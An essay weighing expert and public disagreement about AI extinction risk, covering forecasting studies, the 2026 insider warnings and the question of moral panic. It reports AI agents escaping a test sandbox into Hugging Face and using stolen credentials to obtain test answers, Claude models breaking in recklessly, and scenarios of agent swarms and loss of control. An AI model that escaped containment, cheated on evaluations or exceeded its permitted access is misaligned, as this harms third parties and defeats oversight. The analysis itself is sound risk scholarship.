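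People also choose what to read, so they may know more about a subject because they already believed in it. Astrologers know far more astrological vocabulary than astronomers do and believe in astrology far more, but a lack of reading doesn't explain the astronomers' scepticism. Epidemiologists know more about pandemics than surgeons do and probably worry about them more, but their knowledge gives them good reason to. A correlation between knowledge and belief doesn't show which of these cases AI safety resembles.

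Field's survey also tested whether reading a short passage changed respondents' views. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. The passages had no significant effect. But they took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

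*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event at Harvard that lasted about an hour. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens everyone with extinction, and a moderator raised objections. People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk by an average of 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

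The newcomers raised their estimates after the event, as you would expect if ignorance causes scepticism. But before the event, people who knew more about the subject did not give significantly higher estimates than those who knew less, and afterwards they tended to give lower ones. The study had no control group, its audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote it.

A better study would recruit AI researchers at random and pay half of them to take a 20-hour course on AI safety that includes the work of its best critics. The other half would study something unrelated. Everyone would estimate the risk of catastrophe before the course, just after it and a year later, and take a test of whether they understood the arguments. If researchers are sceptical because they don't know the arguments, the course should raise their estimates. If they read about safety because they are already worried,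 the course should change little, and the members of the other group who were most worried at the start should read the most about safety over the following year. Even a large rise wouldn't prove that the danger is real, because courses can also persuade people of bad arguments.

### What happened when the two sides talked for eight weeks

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He later helped identify superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares them with specialists.

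The institute held a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

Neither the specialists nor the superforecasters have clearly earned more trust since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the specialists did better. They had given an average probability of 24.6% to advances that later happened, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. But being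 more accurate about how fast AI improves doesn't mean the specialists are right about whether it will kill us.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how, in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

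Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. By the end, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%, which was still about 170 times as high as the sceptics'. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard.

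Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for these sceptics' views, since they had spent about two working weeks on the subject and could summarise the other side's case well. But most were professional-standard forecasters rather than AI builders, and the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. Such people may be unusually hard to persuade. Stubbornness is not limited to debates about AI. When researchers asked scholars about their joint projects with intellectual opponents, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated (*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*).

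The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years. That question covered large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute identified four main disagreements:

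- how long AI will take to become far more capable than people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this to happen by 2450.

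The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best would be for METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group to conclude that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said real demonstrations would move them. Asking the same 22 people again would be useful now that AI agents have escaped from closed environments.

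One commenter on the institute's post thinks the result should embarrass the worried side. The commenter argues that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the usual presumption against long arguments about the future. This is a serious point, but these forecasters earned their reputations on short-term questions, and superforecasters as a group had underestimated AI in the earlier tournament.

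### The newest forecasts

The institute now also runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity over a five-year period. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*).

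These estimates depended on the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median probability by 2100 was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. This fivefold difference is large, but far smaller than the gap between the two groups in the 2023 project, so agreeing about the speed of progress would probably not end the dispute.

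Profession also explains little of the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) made 408 comparisons between professional groups on questions about AI progress. About 8% showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The paper also found that differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

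### How the choice of experts changes the answer

In February 2026, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey. Among the 59 who allowed publication of their answers, the median estimated probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers.

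| Group | Date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the eight-week project | May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI Impacts respondents | October 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 | 5% |
| Worried participants in the eight-week project | May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
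| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

Some of these differences come from the questions. The summit's question covered every cause, and one attendee put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. But much of the difference surely comes from who was asked. People who think AI is harmless were unlikely to attend the summit or join the Delphi panel of AI risk specialists. Estimating the danger by polling only the researchers who opposed SB 1047 would be just as misleading.

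The attendees know the subject well, but their estimates of catastrophic risk ranged from 5% to 95%. They differed this much although 73% of them thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. Those who expected AGI sooner gave only slightly higher estimates.

### The certainty trough

Asking the people closest to a technology may not settle a disagreement about it, because they may often be less certain than people one step away. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. Engineers who worked on guidance knew how many things could go wrong. Officials who supported the missiles but didn't do the technical work had fewer doubts. Outsiders and supporters of rival weapons, such as bombers, were very doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance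 from the work dips at the middle group.

MacKenzie offered this as a rough sketch, and it doesn't always hold. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that some climate modellers were so attached to their models that they overlooked faults other atmospheric scientists could see.

If AI fitted the pattern, the people who train the leading models would be less sure of what those models will do than the executives, investors and officials who rely on them. That is plausible, but the best-known builders don't fit it neatly. Hinton fits, since he calls any p(doom) a wild guess. LeCun and Ng have worked just as closely with the technology, but neither sounds uncertain.

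It also isn't clear that anyone has direct knowledge of the risk in dispute. Missile engineers could study test flights, but nobody has tested an AI that surpasses people at everything. A builder may know better than anyone how a current model fails and still know little about the chance of human extinction by 2100.

The Harvard event gives a hint of how people who rely on AI builders' work might become certain. After about an hour, attendees who had known little about the subject rated their confidence in their estimates 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 points for the whole audience. A proper test would ask builders, people who rely on their work, and outsiders for a range as well as a best guess, and compare the widths of the ranges.

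### How to weigh divided experts

Researchers can disagree without any of them being irrational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses Robert Aumann's theorem that ideally rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same probabilities and their rationality and conclusions are common knowledge among them. Real people start with different probabilities. In the eight-week project, the sceptics tended to begin from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. It isn't obvious how much weight each fact deserves.

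Averaging estimates works well when people are answering the same question and their errors are at least partly independent, because high and low errors then tend to cancel. A study of about a million resolved questions found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes, 2026, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*). Those forecasts covered periods of hours to years, so they are weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

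A group forecast can also improve when it leaves out less accurate forecasters. In a 2026 competition between AI forecasting programs and professional forecasters, a team of the ten best programs almost matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 did far worse (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The organisers could identify good programs because the questions had answers, but forecasters of human extinction can't be selected this way because nobody has a track record of predicting it.

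Agreement is worth less when experts have learned from the same teachers, papers and colleagues, because they may share the same mistakes. Suppose n people make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors in 100 people's opinions have a correlation of 0.3, their average is about as informative as the average of three independent opinions. Asking another 900 people like them would add almost nothing. This weakens the evidence from agreement among the summit's attendees, many of whom read the same authors and know one another, and among AI researchers who trained in the same few laboratories. Agreement between people with different backgrounds is stronger evidence. For example, the median expert on the institute's panel gave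 a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

When estimates are far apart, the combined figure also depends heavily on how you average them. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. If you convert both to odds, multiply them, take the square root and convert back, you get about 1.7%. The ordinary average makes sense if you think one group is right but can't tell which. The second method makes more sense if you think both groups are off by a similar factor in opposite directions.

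*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is not always the best tool, because our uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. A similar range for AI risk would show policymakers how much the experts don't know, which an average would hide.

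A wide range of estimates doesn't justify choosing the highest or assuming that the risk is zero. If the only possible estimates were 0.12% and 20%, you would have to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics' 0.12% was right before your own estimate fell below 1%. Someone who concludes that there is no risk because experts disagree is more confident than the sceptics in the eight-week project, many of whom found their own estimates worryingly high.

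## The warnings and rebuttals of September 2026

Between late July and mid-September 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter about slowing down, a researcher quit Anthropic with a warning that reached over 100 million people, and the heads of rival companies agreed that progress should be slower. AI insiders looked most united in their alarm during these weeks, but the people who gave the warnings disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is, when it might come and how to prevent it.

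### The July letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents had used stolen credentials to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

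A week after the disclosure, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition on pacing automated AI research. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. By contrast, few people from the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter of 2023.

The comments that signers left beside their names on the letter show a weaker consensus than the "strong consensus" that Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described to Nolan. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was "yet dangerous". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer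 of Google warned that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, and he signed because he wanted any such attempt to be well planned.

All four could sign honestly because the letter asked only for the means to slow down, which people can want even if they disagree about whether AI is moving too fast now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but its endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, mentions a need to pace AI only "at some point in the future".

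### How many people could have signed?

A copy of the list made on the day of publication has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 on 2 August.

The list doesn't include the number of people who could have signed, and that number depends on whom you count. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so its 191 signers were less than 0.2% of its staff. If you counted only people who work on advanced AI, and Google had 5,000 of them, the share would be almost 4%. The signers' jobs don't show which group to count, because a recruiter at Anthropic and a network engineer at Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did leading researchers.

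The number of signatures gives only a minimum for how many employees supported the letter. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees in July, its 533 signatures would mean that at least 11% of them supported it, assuming every signer meant it.

Some people who hadn't signed the letter may have opposed it, but others hadn't got round to it. The list grew by 190 in its first five days, and none of those people is known to have changed their mind. Some who wanted an immediate ban might have refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. Fear of publicity is a less convincing explanation, since people could sign anonymously and 267 did so on the first day.

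Some junior employees at Anthropic may have felt pressure to sign, too, because its chief executive and several of its co-founders had. Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI. In a later essay, Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Anthropic's 47% share of the first day's signatures is therefore a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

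Just over a hundred current and former employees had supported California's SB 1047 in 2024. The tenfold increase in two years may well reflect growing alarm, but the leading companies have also grown, and the July letter asked for much less than the bill would have required. To learn what employees think, someone would have to poll a random sample at each company anonymously and offer "the current pace is fine" as an answer.

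### Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He added that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

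Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

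Hubinger left out Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, which was about four years away, and gave an estimate for ten years instead. If the risk were 10% over ten years and the same every year, it would be about 4% by the end of 2030. It would be lower if most of the danger came from machines that nobody has built yet. Hubinger said "more than" 10%, so he may think the near-term risk is higher, but his estimate doesn't confirm Coxon's date.

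Coxon also made a claim about what other people believe, and his phrase "the people building AI" could mean all of them or only some. The colleagues who backed him chose their words more carefully. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who used to work at Google DeepMind, called it a "common sentiment" among her peers. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, attributed it to "many researchers".

A researcher who had recently left another AI company told CNN that most people in the field would say there was "some chance" of AI killing everyone (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)). "Some chance" could mean odds as low as one in a million. The statement is consistent with AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which most answers were above zero.

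Some insiders were alarmed without having a probability of catastrophe in mind. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the current pace "frankly terrifying" but said he didn't know how likely extinction was. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure."

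Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the company's board and its safety committee on 9 September. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die" (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). He gave no probability that alignment research will fall short, and the death of most people is not the same as extinction.

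### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September Amodei (2026), the head of the company Coxon had just left, himself wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack.

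Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, though far short of extinction. He feared that the damage would keep growing if more powerful systems were equally misaligned.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so they could check safety practices during training as well as the finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't by itself slow AI development.

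Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two of research on capable models could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to value time more now than in 2023. But slowing down is also harder now, since the companies have more to lose.

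Within days, three men who compete with Amodei to build the most powerful AI had backed his idea. Altman and Musk agreed with him, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports, and Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward".

They had not agreed on a speed. Altman explained that pacing meant development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", not that it should stop (ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026)). If AI tools would let a company make progress twice as fast as last year, and it chose to go only one and a half times as fast, it would have slowed down in Altman's sense while still speeding up. Nobody outside the company could easily tell, because they wouldn't know how fast it could have gone. The promise to admit evaluators, which Altman and Musk also made, is easier to check.

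### Huang and the security specialists

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a conference in San Francisco on 15 September that AI companies should not slow down. "Run as fast as you can," he said. He saw no need for new regulations and advised companies to hold back a product until they knew it was safe, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

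Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies depend on, so Huang has an obvious interest in fast development, but his argument still deserves an answer. Waiting to release a model protects customers from a faulty product, but it wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

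Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that President Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and that the Pentagon also rejected Coxon's warning. Neither is an AI builder, but LeCun and Ng are, and they dismissed the new warnings as they had earlier ones.

The security specialists whom Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* were less dismissive. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, which people have decades of experience handling. He thought better security might be a more attainable first step than alignment. But he declined to predict the future, so he wasn't offering a low estimate of extinction risk.

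Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, sounded closer to Amodei's view. She said that 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way through existing defences, which are designed for human attackers who have to sleep.

Dinaburg's and Coxon's views imply different fixes. If the incidents were mainly failures of containment, companies should build better test environments, as LeCun also recommends. If the agents' goals or judgment were at fault, a better test environment would only hide the problem until release. Anthropic has given both explanations. In July it said that three break-ins by its Claude models were more a failure of operations than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations can be true, since a badly configured test made it possible for the models to break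 in, and they chose to do it.

Few named employees of the leading laboratories publicly disputed the danger that September. Hadfield's comment in July is one of the clearest signs of disagreement, though he had signed the letter. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta held that safety was up to each AI company, but that is a disagreement about coordination rather than the risk. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her in 2020, argued that companies talk about extinction to avoid discussing actual harms such as autonomous weapons.

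The shortage of open dissent doesn't show that everyone else agreed with Coxon. An employee who thought the risk was negligible had little to gain by saying so to millions of frightened people, especially under a viral post by a former colleague. Reporters were also looking for insiders who were afraid. Zeteo's article, for example, listed nine experts who said AI could kill us all.

### What the warners disagreed about

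| Person | Probability | Timing | What they did or wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | gave no figure | possibly by the end of the decade, or in the 2030s | resigned and called for "radical action" to slow AI |
| Hubinger | over 10% for human extinction | within ten years | stayed at Anthropic to work on alignment |
| Christiano | a "meaningful risk" of losing control for good | very near term | joined OpenAI's board |
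| Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (2025) | 6 to 12 months for a swarm that could take over the internet | slower progress, outside evaluators, no general pause |

Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had failed to say what people should do. Coxon later gave a partial answer in an online question session. He wanted developers to slow down and prioritize useful applications, such as healthcare discoveries, over raw intelligence, and he thought this could reduce the risk to 0%. Amodei, who stayed in the industry, wrote that nobody can reduce the risk to precisely zero.

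Coxon's specific dispute with Anthropic's leaders was over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to their race towards self-improving AI. Someone who thinks such an agreement is possible has a strong reason to demand that everyone stop racing, while someone who thinks it is impossible may conclude that a careful company should stay in front. Two people could therefore agree on how great the danger is and still disagree about whether to work at Anthropic.

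In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposed laws to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, to limit how fast AI improves itself, and to pace development at the frontier.

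The third reason matters most, because an unsafe superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This complaint is reasonable, given Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's statement doesn't contradict Amodei outright, since a problem can be solvable before anyone knows how to solve it.

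Amodei also objects to treating the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do. Hubinger could accept that and still say 10%, by estimating how likely people are to choose badly. But if Amodei is right, people who agree on the 10% can still draw opposite conclusions from it. One may believe that careful companies can bring the risk down to 1%, while another may believe that those companies brought it up to 10% by joining the race.

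Politicians used the warnings to support measures that some of the people who gave them oppose. Senator Bernie Sanders told the public that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future, and announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei is one of those people, but he opposes a pause.

### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

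People can sign because they fear extinction and Anthropic is building what it warns about, or because they find that fear absurd and object to Anthropic spreading it or to proposals that would burden other companies. If Anthropic stopped training new models, the first group would be relieved, but the second might be appalled. Signers of the July letter could at least explain themselves in published comments, which revealed a disagreement between Edwards-Appell and Hadfield that a list of names would have hidden.

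## Is the alarm a panic?

Most Americans polled in September 2026 said AI might destroy humanity. The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The destruction of humanity by AI was "almost certain" to 17%, while 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

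A warning went viral, and within days a majority feared extinction. This looks a lot like a panic, and it can be tested more carefully against Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda's five criteria for a moral panic: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility.

### Concern, hostility and volatility

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

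Many of them had been worried before September, though not very deeply. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some of the 27% may have expected extinction in the distant future or doubted that politicians could prevent it. Others probably felt a vague unease and agreed when a pollster put it into words.

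The evidence of hostility is mixed. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction really believe it. If the two samples are comparable, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but think their warnings are sincere. The executives also don't resemble the folk devils of earlier panics. Garland lists the presence of marginalised outsiders among the conditions that favour a panic, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most powerful people in business.

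AI systems might make better folk devils, especially after Amodei compared a group of AI agents to a fanatical collective. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own. But when Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents.

AI researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk show little sign of sudden change. In AI Impacts surveys, the median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 5% both in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and in October 2023, after the pause letter and the statement on extinction. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median could have stayed the same despite a small shift in opinion, but a panic should have caused a large shift.

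Public opinion has changed more, though mostly over years. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between Quinnipiac's March and September 2026 polls, although that question was not about extinction.

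It is too early to know whether the fear will fade. Even if it does, that wouldn't prove it was a panic, because people also stop worrying about a danger once somebody has dealt with it.

### How much agreement, and among whom?

Americans agree about AI more than they do about most political subjects. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

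Democrats and Republicans agree less about how serious the danger is and how fast AI should develop. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of only 10 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a gap of 22 points, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI is developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

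The share of people who say they want to stop AI development also depends on the options a poll gives them. When Politico's pollsters offered a pause or continued development, 48% chose the pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continued development would probably accept a slowdown.

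The AI Impacts surveys found AI researchers deeply split. It is harder to say whether they are more split than the public, because nobody knows which percentage a person has in mind when calling a risk "moderate". A researcher who puts the risk at 5% might choose either "moderate" or "very small".

Researchers and the public may well disagree more about whether AI is useful to ordinary people than about extinction. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. The questions and dates differ, but the gap is large.

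The alarm roughly meets the consensus criterion if the relevant group is the American public. It fails the stricter version that Stuart Hall and his colleagues used, which also requires the experts to agree.

### Does dissent rescue the panic model?

Panic models don't easily explain warnings from people who build AI, but the disagreement among builders suggests a way to defend these models. LeCun and Ng build AI and aren't afraid of it, so something other than building AI must explain who is alarmed. Membership of a subculture is an obvious candidate, since many of the most worried people read the same writers, attend the same meetings and work for the same few organisations. On this view, the alarm belongs to a community that happens to include some builders, and panic models can treat that community like any other frightened one.

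This argument explains the most extreme estimates well, such as those from the 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety. It does not explain the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys, which held even among researchers who had thought little about the subject and are unlikely to have picked up the fear at safety conferences. It also does not explain why Hinton and Bengio became alarmed late in long careers outside the subculture.

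A defender of the model could answer that professionals panic too. Garland mentions the British scare of the early 1990s over satanic ritual abuse of children, which he considers entirely delusional. Social workers and therapists helped spread it, though they knew far more about child abuse than the public did. But they relied on stories, and investigators who looked for the physical traces such events would have left found none. An AI builder's worry rests partly on the behaviour of systems that other builders can examine, and partly on a guess about systems that don't exist yet. The comparison fits the guess much better than the observed behaviour.

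The subculture argument also applies to the sceptics. LeCun and Ng have long been part of communities that value open research and open models, and their friends may influence them as much as Hubinger's colleagues influence him. Learning where a belief came from can help you judge how much independent support it has, but not whether it is true.

Sociologists have become less strict about requiring consensus in a moral panic. In 1995 Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton argued that modern moral panics are contested. Garland, drawing on their work, explains that when Stanley Cohen studied the mods and rockers, a fairly cohesive establishment and few news outlets could make the public reaction look unified. Since then more kinds of media have appeared, other experts dispute alarming claims, and activists speak up for the people under attack. Some episodes that begin as panics now end as culture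 wars, in which the accused defend themselves. Public opinion on AI may be going the same way, since conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023 and are now much less so.

McRobbie and Thornton's point means that the dissent of LeCun and Ng doesn't refute the panic model. But if a panic can occur with or without agreement, agreement can't help anyone recognise one, so the dissent doesn't support the model either.

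### Disproportionate to what?

Whether the alarm is a panic therefore depends on whether it is disproportionate to the harm. Polls can measure what Goode calls the public's fervour, but measuring the harm requires evidence that doesn't come from the people who are alarmed.

In Garland's example, the killing of several teenagers in London in early 2007 set off a national debate about whether parts of British society were out of control, but police figures showed that murders and gun crime were falling. Experts' probabilities of extinction can't be used to check the alarm about AI in the same way, because they are part of that alarm.

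The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project ended with a median estimate of 0.12% for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. If such a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive today, the expected toll would average about 125,000 deaths a year, roughly a tenth of the number who die on the world's roads. The same calculation gives eight deaths a year for Ng's illustrative figure of one in ten million over a century, and about 20 million a year for the worried group's 20%.

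These averages are artificial, because in almost every possible future either nobody dies this way or nearly everyone does. Some existential catastrophes would also leave survivors, and Ng's figure covers only one scenario. But the averages still show that the argument about disproportion is circular, because calling the alarm a panic assumes that the lower figure is closer to the truth. Halting AI development to save eight lives a year would be an absurd overreaction. If the true figure were 20 million, a poll in which less than half the public wanted a pause would be evidence of complacency.

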